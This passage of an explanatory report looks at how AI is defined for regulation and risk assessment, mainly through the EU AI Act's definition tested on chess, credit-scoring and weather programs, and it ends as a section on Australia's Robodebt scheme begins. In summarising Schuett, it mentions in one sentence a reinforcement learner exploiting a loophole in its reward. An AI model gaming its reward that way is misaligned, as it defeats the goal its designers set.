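# What counts as artificial intelligence when assessing risk: the category and its boundaries

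## What "artificial intelligence" covers and how its borders are drawn

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people associate with intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a move in a game. The term also refers to the machines themselves, and it has this meaning in statutes, export rules, risk assessments and economic forecasts. Researchers and lawmakers have never agreed on a definition, which matters because the label can determine which programs a law covers and which dangers an assessor looks for. Much important computing, including weather models and the formulas banks use to estimate losses, falls near the edge of the category or just outside it.

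The American computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" with colleagues in 1955. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) described AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" and defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He admitted that nobody could yet say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He also treated intelligence as a matter of degree, whereas a law has to specify whether or not a system counts as AI. For example, he considered a program that performs impressively using a few well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent".

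### Four kinds of computing and where they overlap

A statistical model is a formula with parameters that someone estimates from data. An estate agent with records of 200 flat sales might write price = a + b × floor area, and have a computer find the values of a and b that minimise the sum of the squared errors over all 200 sales. If b is 4,000, each extra square metre is associated with a price 4,000 euros higher. This method is called linear regression. Logistic regression, a close relative, instead gives a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

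Machine learning means fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of writing every rule by hand. To build a spam filter, a programmer collects thousands of messages that people have labelled as spam or genuine, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its classifications mostly match the labels. Many such programs are neural networks, which are long formulas made of layers of simple units, with from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers.

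Physics simulation computes how a system evolves by solving equations that describe it. Take a metal rod at 20 degrees, with one end held at 100. The program divides the rod into short segments and, at each tick of a simulated clock, applies a rule from the physics of heat:

new temperature = old temperature + k × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × old temperature)

Here k depends on the metal, the length of a segment and the length of a tick. With k = 0.25, the segment beside the hot end goes from 20 to 20 + 0.25 × (100 + 20 − 40) = 40 degrees after one tick, and the heat moves further down the rod with each later tick. The program calculates these temperatures from the equation, so it doesn't need examples of heated rods the way the spam filter needs examples.

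High-performance computing means running very large calculations on many processors at once, whatever the method. If an engineer simulates a reactor vessel divided into a billion cells instead of the rod, one processor is too slow, but ten thousand processors can each take a hundred thousand cells and exchange temperatures along their shared edges after every tick. The same machine could also train a neural network. McCarthy thought that using many processors only added speed, and wrote that "Parallelism itself presents no advantages".

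These categories overlap. The computer finds a and b in the flat-price formula by reducing error on known examples. It finds the billions of numbers in a neural network on the same principle, usually by adjusting each one slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A logistic regression is mathematically a neural network with a single unit.

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, distinguished "two cultures in the use of statistical modeling" by how their members work. Members of the first assume that a random process of known form generated the data, then estimate its parameters and check the fit, usually with linear or logistic regression. Members of the second treat the process as unknown, search for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy. They favour decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and neural networks. Breiman guessed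 that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, describes the split as one between statisticians and computer scientists.

Breiman's own consulting work shows that the formula used is a poor guide to which side of the split a project falls on. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for an attempt to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. Breiman and his colleagues had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large linear regressions to the first five years and kept the last two for testing. The project failed because the final formula raised too many false alarms. That formula was a textbook statistical model, but the team fitted it on one set of data, tested it on another and cared mainly about prediction, as machine-learning engineers do today.

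A learned emulator is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce all or part of a physics simulation with less computation. An engineer could run the rod program 50,000 times with different metals and starting temperatures, record the inputs and outputs, and train a neural network on the pairs. The network then estimates the final temperatures without stepping through the ticks. It is machine learning by method, but all its training data came from a simulation. An emulator can also replace one slow component of a larger simulation, which makes the program part equations and part network.

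### By technique, by capability, by likeness to a mind

The most concrete way to define AI is to list techniques. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reprints a hundred legal texts, including a 2022 Canadian bill that named genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning. An inspector can check for these by looking at how a program works. The drafters then added "or another technique", which removes most of the precision, but they had a reason, because lists go out of date quickly. Weitzel gives the example of a rule on abusive images that defines AI by generative adversarial networks, a common way of making pictures in 2018. By 2024 the usual method was the diffusion model, which the rule would not have covered.

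Other definitions are based on what a system can do. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions by psychologists and drew on their common features to write their own, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins when right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent works this out after some rounds and changes its guess. The framework does not specify the agent's inner workings, because Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities a system has, including ones humans lack. The heated-rod program has no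 goals and takes no actions, so it does not count as an agent. The definition is still in use but has not become the only accepted one, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents it as one of several.

Lawmakers use a much less demanding definition. The 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. It does not require a system to work in a wide range of environments, so it could include a weather simulation or a regression that predicts apartment prices.

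The last approach defines AI by its likeness to a mind, which in the older version is a human mind. A US Department of Defense strategy, quoted by O'Shaughnessy (2022) in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, refers to machines performing "tasks that normally require human intelligence". Weitzel objects that human likeness is a bad proxy for power. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by spotting keywords. A sentence containing "mother", for example, drew the reply "Tell me more about your family". ELIZA's script filled only a page and a half, yet it convinced many users that it was intelligent. A definition based on human likeness includes ELIZA but could exclude a powerful machine whose strengths are unlike ours.

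A narrower form counts a system as AI if it is mind-like, meaning that it handles many kinds of task, models its surroundings and plans towards goals, without comparing it with people. Systems can be mind-like to different degrees, and being mind-like in this sense does not imply consciousness. Some risk assessments rely on planning and agency in this way. Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, sort academic definitions by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and whether the standard is human or rational performance. They find that policy definitions are mostly based on rational behaviour.

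The choice of definition affects whether ordinary programs count as AI. A logistic regression that scores loan applicants is AI under the OECD's wording and under a list of techniques that includes statistical methods, but it does not resemble a mind. A chess program that searches millions of positions plans ahead, which is one mark of a mind-like system, but it can only play chess.

### The AI effect

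Chess also shows why the border keeps moving. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Kasparov later called it "as intelligent as an alarm clock". McCarthy wrote that chess programs substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding". People in the field call this pattern the AI effect. Once a machine can do a task, people stop seeing the task as a sign of intelligence and stop calling the program AI. A remark attributed to McCarthy is that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Legg and Hutter describe the same change for memory and arithmetic, which were once hallmarks of human intelligence and are now trivial for a machine.

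Weitzel cites an experiment on the effect that Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published in 2023. Participants read about either trees or recent advances in AI, then rated how essential attributes such as calculating and loving are to being human. Those who read about AI gave more weight to attributes that machines lack. The finding fits the AI effect but supports it only indirectly, because participants rated what makes someone human, not which programs count as AI.

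The effect complicates risk assessment because a technique tends to lose the AI label once it works reliably, which is also when banks, hospitals and governments start to depend on it. Marketing, by contrast, broadens the label's use. O'Shaughnessy notes that companies sell some products as AI that their own engineers would call "classic statistical methods".

### Schuett's case against the word

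A written definition can resist this drift because its text stays fixed while everyday usage changes. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett makes this point but still thinks legislators should drop the term "artificial intelligence". His paper *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, revised after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021) derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law. One is that a definition must not be over-inclusive, which comes from proportionality, the principle that a law should go no further than its purpose needs. Another is precision, which comes from legal certainty and from the US doctrine that a statute is void if ordinary people must guess at its meaning. Schuett then grades existing definitions of AI, a process he calls subjective, and compares them with definitions of particular techniques, uses and capabilities.

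| Requirement | What it means | "AI" | Techniques | Uses | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in every case that needs regulation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Gives a clear answer for a particular case | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Non-experts can apply it, at least in principle | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
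| Practicable | Takes little effort and only information usually at hand | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible | Survives technical progress | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

The failures in the "AI" column include covering too much and covering too little. A definition based on achieving goals includes game-playing programs that threaten nobody. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goal, even though that failure makes it more dangerous. Many definitions are also imprecise because they refer to human intelligence, which is disputed, or replace "intelligence" with the equally vague "goal". Schuett doubts that any definition of AI could meet all six requirements, because the term will always cover systems with very different risks. He answers the objection that courts routinely deal with vague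 words by arguing that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguer ones, and that leaving the matter to judges would only pass the problem to them.

He proposes that legislators start from the risk and name its causes: how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from reward signals and may exploit a loophole in the reward. Facial recognition endangers privacy however well it works. A system that can manipulate physical objects could injure people directly. Since no single category is enough, he combines them, and his sample clause covers "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples).

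Each added condition shrinks the set of systems covered, as the second row of the table shows. If a police force bought a face-matching program trained without labelled examples, the sample clause would not apply, even though being misidentified would be just as harmful.

The best argument for a general term is that it can cover risks no one has thought of yet, which a list cannot name. O'Shaughnessy points to the OECD's 2019 wording, which arguably left out programs that generate text and images; a later European draft had to add "content" to the outputs it named. Definitions that refer to human intelligence are vague, but they cover such developments without amendment. O'Shaughnessy advises regulators to begin with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement or a specific harm calls for it. Even Schuett concedes that listing uses is less fruitful for future systems that match people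 across most cognitive tasks, because generality is their defining feature, and he relies instead on capabilities such as self-improvement. Language models already pose this difficulty, since the same model can draft contracts and write software.

Broad definitions can also cause problems. O'Shaughnessy describes a task force that New York's city council set up in 2017 to study the city's use of automated decision systems. One agency complained that the proposed definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets, and by the end of its eighteen-month term the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight. Weitzel suggests that a definition's breadth should depend on what the law regulates. In his view, a law on autonomous weapons should err towards covering too much, because a missed system could kill people, while a law on telemarketing can safely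 miss some systems. O'Shaughnessy prefers a broad definition in the statute, with agencies writing precise ones under it. Schuett sees a similar structure in the European draft of 2021. He calls its definition of AI an "empty shell" and finds the substance in the attached lists of techniques and uses.

### A hundred legal definitions

Weitzel surveyed how one hundred laws, strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies define AI, and sorted the wording of each definition by hand. Thirty-two of the texts contain no definition, including the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 AI safety summit, and China's binding rules on generative AI. Of the hundred texts, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making, 46 learning or adapting, 42 the production of outputs, 36 some imitation of human abilities and 17 a specific technique. Most definitions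 combine several of these elements. The only pair that tends not to occur together is imitating humans and producing outputs, so drafters seem to choose between defining AI by its likeness to a mind and defining it by its observable performance.

Weitzel calculates that a quarter of the jurisdictions in his sample define AI in terms that, read literally, would include a sundial. Some definitions cover any "engineered" system, and people design sundials using astronomy. Others require that a system "infer" its output from its input, and a sundial turns the angle of the sun into the hour. A judge would probably reject this reading, because courts also consider a law's purpose, so the figure is better evidence of loose drafting than of how the laws would apply in practice. The sample is also incomplete. Weitzel drew it from news reports, tracking services, law firms' bulletins and similar sources,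 and his appendix contains bills, such as the Canadian one, although he set out to include only adopted texts.

Bezerra and colleagues reached a similar verdict using a different method. They scored proposed definitions from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Brazil against examples of AI, other computing and work outside computing, and rated none of them fit for regulation. The European draft, for instance, covered all of mathematical optimisation. However, their test assumes an agreed list of what is and is not AI, so it can identify a definition that departs from expert usage but cannot settle the cases on which experts disagree.

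Weitzel also found that 48 of the texts apply to a "system" and that none of them defines where a system ends. He gives the hypothetical example of a program for hiring outdoor workers that uses a weather app to estimate how many workers are needed. Hiring is a high-risk use under European law, and it is unclear whether the weather app becomes part of the regulated system. A simulation with one learned component raises the same problem, because either the whole program or only the trained part could count as AI.

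The nine cases that follow, beginning with the European Union's definition, bear on three questions:

- Where does the boundary of AI lie when a definition meets an actual program?
- Can computing that does not resemble a mind greatly speed up science?
- Does the label "AI" help anyone judge how dangerous a system is?

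## The European Union's definition, tested on four programs

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and requires transparency for some others. Nearly all of these rules apply only to an "AI system" as Article 3(1) defines it. If a bank's scoring software falls outside that definition, the bank has no duties under the Act for it. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which includes a threshold of 10^25 training operations.

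### From a list of techniques to "inference"

The Commission's first proposal, from April 2021, defined AI by technique. Software was an AI system if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex and it could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. The annex listed three groups of techniques: (a) machine learning, (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and (c) "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

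The computer scientist Patrick Glauner, who gave evidence on the proposal to committees of the German and French parliaments, complained that its definition covered almost all software. Glauner (2021) argues in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that a program that computes the mean of some numbers uses a statistical procedure and is therefore "AI". This is a fair reading of the definition, but the definition's breadth is a weaker guide to the burden on companies, because the proposal's heavy duties fell on high-risk uses, and few programs that compute a mean have such a use.

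The final Act has no such annex. Article 3(1) describes an AI system in a single sentence, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide into seven elements:

1. It is "a machine-based system". The Commission includes quantum computers and even biological material, provided that it computes.
2. It is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A program meets this condition if it produces an output that no person specified exactly, even when a person types in every input.
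3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means that it may go on learning while in use. The word "may" makes this element optional.
4. It works "for explicit or implicit objectives". Developers write an explicit objective into the program, such as minimising an error. An implicit one shows only in how the program behaves.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
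6. The outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
7. The outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", so an effect on other software is enough.

Most of these exclude very little. Villalobos-Quesada notes in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* that a spell checker with hand-written rules, a tax calculator and an appointment scheduler satisfy the first, fourth, sixth and seventh. The third is optional, and neither the Act nor the Commission specifies how much autonomy the second requires. That leaves inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". The Commission bases this on recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which says the definition should separate AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and should not cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

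The Commission gives more weight to the word "how" in the definition than to the ordinary meaning of "infer", which is to draw a conclusion from evidence. A tax calculator arguably infers in that ordinary sense when it turns an income into a tax bill. Recital 12 uses "infer" both for obtaining an output from an input and for deriving a model or algorithm from data, and the Commission associates the second meaning mainly with the phase when developers build the system. A spam filter trained on labelled messages therefore qualifies. The seven elements do not all have to be present in both the building and use phases, so a filter that never changes after training can still be an AI system.

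Recital 12 names two families of techniques that make inference possible. The first is machine learning. The second is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". In paragraph 39 of the guidelines, the Commission lists the second family's techniques, closely following group (b) of the 2021 annex and adding "search and optimisation methods" from group (c). The only techniques left out from the old annex are statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation. The legislators replaced a list of techniques with a general criterion, but the Commission then needed most of the old list to explain it. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI systems?* that the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" remains vague when applied to real examples.

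### The four exclusions

Paragraphs 41 to 51 then exclude some systems from the definition. The European Commission accepts that these systems can infer, but only "in a narrow manner", because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

The simplest exclusion, basic data processing, covers programs that follow fixed instructions, such as a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month, and software that only describes data, such as a sales dashboard. Classical heuristics are rules of thumb that find a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program. Simple prediction systems include one that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. The Commission concedes that some of these prediction systems technically use machine learning, but excludes any system whose "performance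 can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule".

The last and most disputed exclusion covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, the search for the values that make some quantity as large or small as possible. It also covers systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". One example is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and share out bandwidth. The Commission excludes these systems because, it says, they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this.

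The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organisation, objected to these reasons in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It considers the age of a method irrelevant and finds performance a strange ground for exclusion. Lawyers writing for the blog Data Protection Report suggest that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose dangers people do not yet fully understand. That would explain some leniency towards old methods. But a supervisor can learn little from long experience with regression in general about whether one bank's new model treats applicants fairly. Under a separate rule in the Act, high-risk systems already on the market by a cut-off date are exempt from most duties until their design changes significantly. The exclusion goes further, because it would also exempt a regression that a bank builds from scratch next year.

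Villalobos-Quesada points out that the Commission sets no threshold for its performance test, so nobody can tell how much better than an average a prediction must be before the system counts as AI. A system that performs poorly can also be dangerous, as in Schuett's example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians.

The exclusions also conflict with the recital they are meant to explain. Recital 12 says that the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The ICCL reads this to mean that any one of the three is enough. In paragraph 46, the Commission describes basic data processing as involving none of the three at any stage of a system's life. Yet paragraph 42 refers to models that can infer but are still basic data processing. On the Commission's own description, it is hard to see how any model could count as basic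 data processing.

### Four programs

The results below come from applying the definition literally to four programs, each of which tests a different part of it: a minimax chess program, a logistic-regression credit score, a neural network inside a weather simulation, and a weather model learned entirely from data.

| Program | 2021 proposal | Article 3(1) with recital 12 | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
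| Chess program using minimax | AI system (search) | Unclear | Outside under paragraph 48, although paragraph 39 lists search |
| Credit score using logistic regression | AI system (statistics) | Probably an AI system | Disputed |
| Neural network for cloud physics inside a weather simulation | AI system (machine learning) | Probably an AI system | Outside under paragraph 43 |
| Weather model learned wholly from data | AI system (machine learning) | AI system | AI system, with a doubt about some training methods |

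### The chess program

A minimax program looks several moves ahead and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose it has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can reach positions that the program scores at +3 or −5. After the second, the possible scores are +1 and 0. The first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0, so the program plays the second. A programmer wrote the scoring rule, which might give nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, and nothing in the program comes from data.

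The program chooses moves that nobody specified, has the objective of winning and produces decisions. It is less clear whether it infers. It searches a symbolic representation of the board, which fits the second family of techniques in recital 12 and the word "search" in paragraph 39. But people alone wrote its rules, and the same recital gives that as a reason to exclude a system. Paragraph 48 resolves the question for this program only, excluding minimax chess on the ground that it needs no "prior learning from data".

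Excluding programs because they don't learn from data would also exclude expert systems. Paragraph 39 gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but their developers wrote down what doctors knew rather than having the systems learn it from data. A legal analysis in Data Protection Report finds no clear logic separating the two paragraphs and traces the contradiction to recital 12, which excludes rules that people define but includes logic-based systems built from such rules. Elsewhere the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", which casts doubt on its own example.

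One possible way to reconcile the paragraphs is to count search as an AI technique when a program uses it to reason from facts and rules to a conclusion, but not when the program only compares scores from a rule of thumb. This distinction is weak, since valuing a queen at nine points also draws on expert knowledge. The problem matters outside chess because an employer could use hand-written scores and a search procedure to choose among job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use under the Act, and the guidelines don't clearly settle whether that program would be an AI system.

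### The credit score

According to finance associations in the EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), credit scores rest mostly on traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. A very small one might work like this:

z = −3 + 4 × (debt as a share of income) + 0.8 × (missed payments last year)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant whose debts equal half a year's income and who missed one payment has z = −3 + 2 + 0.8 = −0.2, which gives a probability of about 45 per cent. Without the missed payment, the probability is 27 per cent. The bank's staff chose the two variables, and a computer found the numbers −3, 4 and 0.8 by searching for the values that best fitted past borrowers' records.

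On the wording of the Act, this looks like an AI system. The computer derived a model from data, which is inference under recital 12, and the score is a prediction that affects a person. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines makes the answer less clear because it is badly written. It covers systems used to "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods "such as" regression. Read strictly, it excludes from the definition a program that speeds up regression, but not regression itself. Regression is also an odd example of an optimisation method, since it is a model and an optimisation method is used to find its parameters.

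The ICCL argues for the strict reading based on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently with adjustments to its "decision making models". Using logistic regression to decide who may receive a public benefit involves the second kind, so the ICCL concludes this use remains within the Act. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission probably did not mean to exclude regression itself.

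Law firms mostly read the paragraph the other way. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI System?* (2025) lists linear regression among tools that are not AI systems. The lawyers at Data Protection Report are more careful, saying that regression "could" fall outside the definition, that this would free many credit and insurance models from the high-risk rules, and that courts and supervisors may not agree. The Commission's reasoning gives this reading some support, because it refers to many years of established use, which describes regression much better than it describes software that accelerates regression with machine learning.

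The drafting history also suggests that officials were arguing about regression itself. In December 2024, Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex reported in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) that the Commission had told member states it considered regression techniques to be AI, while banks were lobbying to have them excluded. Two months later, he reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines. The Commission published them the next day, 6 February, and formally adopted them in July. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, says it and other finance groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. The awkward sentence may be a compromise,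 though none of these accounts shows how the final wording came about.

Besides relying on paragraph 42, German banks and insurers argue in the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) that people fix the structure of a regression, that anyone can trace the effect of each variable, and that the model does not change by itself. They accept that regression can be part of an AI system when a larger process regularly retrains it and generates new variables. Their arguments are good reasons to think a regression is easier to audit than a neural network, but weaker reasons to exclude it from the definition in Article 3(1), which does not mention traceability and makes adaptiveness optional. Staying fixed after training also does not distinguish a regression from a large neural network, which can do the same.

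Villalobos-Quesada tested the definition on SPIDeRR, a real regression program that uses an online questionnaire to estimate how likely a person is to have a rheumatic disease. Researchers chose its variables, and a computer fitted the weights. She found both inference and some autonomy while the researchers were building the program, but very little of either in the finished product, which applies a formula that a person could calculate by hand. One could argue that the finished product matters more, because the Act regulates what companies put on the market. But the Commission states that the elements need not persist through both phases, which suggests that inference and autonomy during building also count. She reached no conclusive answer, and the same reasoning applies to the credit score.

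### The two weather models

A physics-based weather simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. The boxes are kilometres wide, while cloud droplets are far smaller than a millimetre, so the simulation needs an approximate formula for how droplets form, merge and fall. Developers can replace this formula with a learned emulator, which is a neural network trained on the results of a detailed calculation of these processes.

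The network uses machine learning, but paragraph 43 gives almost exactly this case, "cloud microphysics or turbulence", as an example of a system outside the definition. The European Commission explains that the learned part only improves computational performance and feeds an established physics model. Its other reason for this group of exclusions is long-established use, which fits this case badly because neural networks for cloud physics are much newer than the simulations that use them.

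The exclusion clearly covers a network that gives the same forecast faster. It is less clear whether it covers one trained on observations to make the forecast more accurate, since the Commission describes the excluded models as "maintaining performance". The Commission also does not say how much of the simulation developers can replace before it becomes an AI system. They could replace the cloud formula this year, the turbulence formula next year and the treatment of sunlight after that. Weitzel's complaint that laws do not define where a system ends applies here too.

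Some weather models are learned wholly from data, without equations for air or heat. Developers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state, then feed each prediction back in to forecast later days. Such models now compete with physics-based ones in accuracy. They have six of the definition's seven elements, lacking only the optional one. The exclusion for simple prediction does not apply, because no basic statistical rule could match their performance.

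Paragraph 43 also covers machine learning used for "accelerating traditional physics-based simulations". Read literally, it might exclude a network trained to reproduce a complete weather simulation but include an identical network trained on recorded weather. The records themselves come partly from physics models, which forecasters use to fill the gaps between measurements.

The guidelines separate the hybrid simulation from the fully learned model by how people built them, which does not indicate who relies on the forecast. If a forecast misses a storm, the damage is the same whichever kind of model produced it. The distinction could still matter for safety if the two kinds of model fail in different ways, but the Commission does not give that as a reason.

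### How much depends on the answer

The European Commission can answer much of this criticism. It says the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. It warns against applying the definition mechanically and says no complete list of systems inside or outside it is possible. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025), the Commission also expects the guidelines to "evolve over time". Its strongest point is that the "vast majority" of AI systems carry no duties under the Act, because these depend on how people use a system.

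This defence works well for three of the four programs, but not for the credit score. Playing chess is not a high-risk use, and weather forecasting as such is not in the Act's original list of high-risk uses, so an unclear classification matters little to their developers. But under the Commission's 2026 draft on high-risk systems, the law firm William Fry notes, an AI system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does. Whether the bank must comply therefore depends only on whether its program meets the definition of AI. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Data Protection Report.

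The same lawyers advise companies to ask first whether a tool does something the Act prohibits or treats as high-risk, and to examine the definition only if it does. For prohibited practices, they think checking the definition may not be worthwhile, since such practices are likely to raise serious problems under other laws anyway. Schuett recommended a similar approach to legislators, but the companies' lawyers now have to apply it under a statute that still depends on whether a tool counts as AI.

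Uncertainty also causes problems for people who want to comply. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has already seen overly cautious interpretations of the definition in practice, and that a Dutch organisation advises others to err on the side of caution. If supervisors in different countries disagree, the same scoring model could count as an AI system in one country and ordinary software in another.

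### Amendments, supervisors and courts

Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change its definition of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes Article 3 only by rewriting the definition of a "safety component" and adding definitions of small and medium-sized companies. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks.

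The Commission has also kept its interpretation of the definition, at least formally. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, repeat Article 3(1) word for word, require a system to meet it before its risk is considered, and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for its meaning. In April, the German Banking Industry Committee had reported "indications" that the Commission's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods, as well as difficulties at some national supervisors. It did not specify the indications or name the supervisors, and it was lobbying for a particular outcome. In June, the German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), still saw considerable room for interpretation in how the definition applies to linear and logistic regression.

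Financial authorities have tended to side with the banks. The European Central Bank (2026) issued an opinion on the amendments in March. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, it proposed clarifying that regression models for credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk AI, because they are transparent and well established. That would settle the practical question without deciding whether regression is AI. Burning Cost (2026), a website about insurance pricing, reports that the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, cited paragraph 42 in its own opinion. Neither authority can give a binding interpretation of Article 3(1).

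The first two cases on the Act to reach the Court of Justice are not directly about the definition. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) describes one, in which a telecoms company sued a customer in Sofia over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The other case concerns results that an algorithm generated for an expert's report. One of its questions, reprinted by EU Law Radar, is whether a national court may ask about a provision that is in force but not yet applicable. Smith (2026) wrote in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. The definition could still come up if the court reaches the substance of the Sofia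 case, because Article 86 covers only decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, and software that merely applies a tariff may not be an AI system.

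## Welfare debts and bank models: harm from simple statistics

The European Commission interprets the European definition as excluding software that applies fixed rules or takes a simple average. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used software of this kind to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission (a public inquiry with legal powers) into the scheme and reported in July 2023. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reprints her overview.

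### How the program calculated a debt

Australian law ties income support to what a person earned in each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings as they go. Employers separately tell the tax office how much they paid each worker and over what period, which may be given only as the financial year. The Department of Human Services had compared these two sets of records for years. When the records differed substantially, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the discrepancy, asked the employer for precise figures. Officers carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year.

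Robodebt automated most of this work in four steps:

1. The program compared the income an employer had reported with the income the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
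4. Wherever this average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment. The department added a 10 per cent penalty and recovered the money from current benefits, through debt collectors or out of tax refunds.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year. The program divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

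The size of her debt depends on the benefit rules, which are invented for this example. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. She can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She correctly received A$500 in each fortnight without work, but the program calculates a reduction of 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450, which leaves only A$50. Although she owes nothing, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, and the penalty raises it to A$6,435.

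The division correctly gives her average income of A$1,000 a fortnight, and the program would have given the right answer for someone who earned that amount every fortnight. The error is treating a yearly average as proof of what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits people whose earnings are stable all year. It is especially bad for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He warned about the problem in 2017, when, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

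### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

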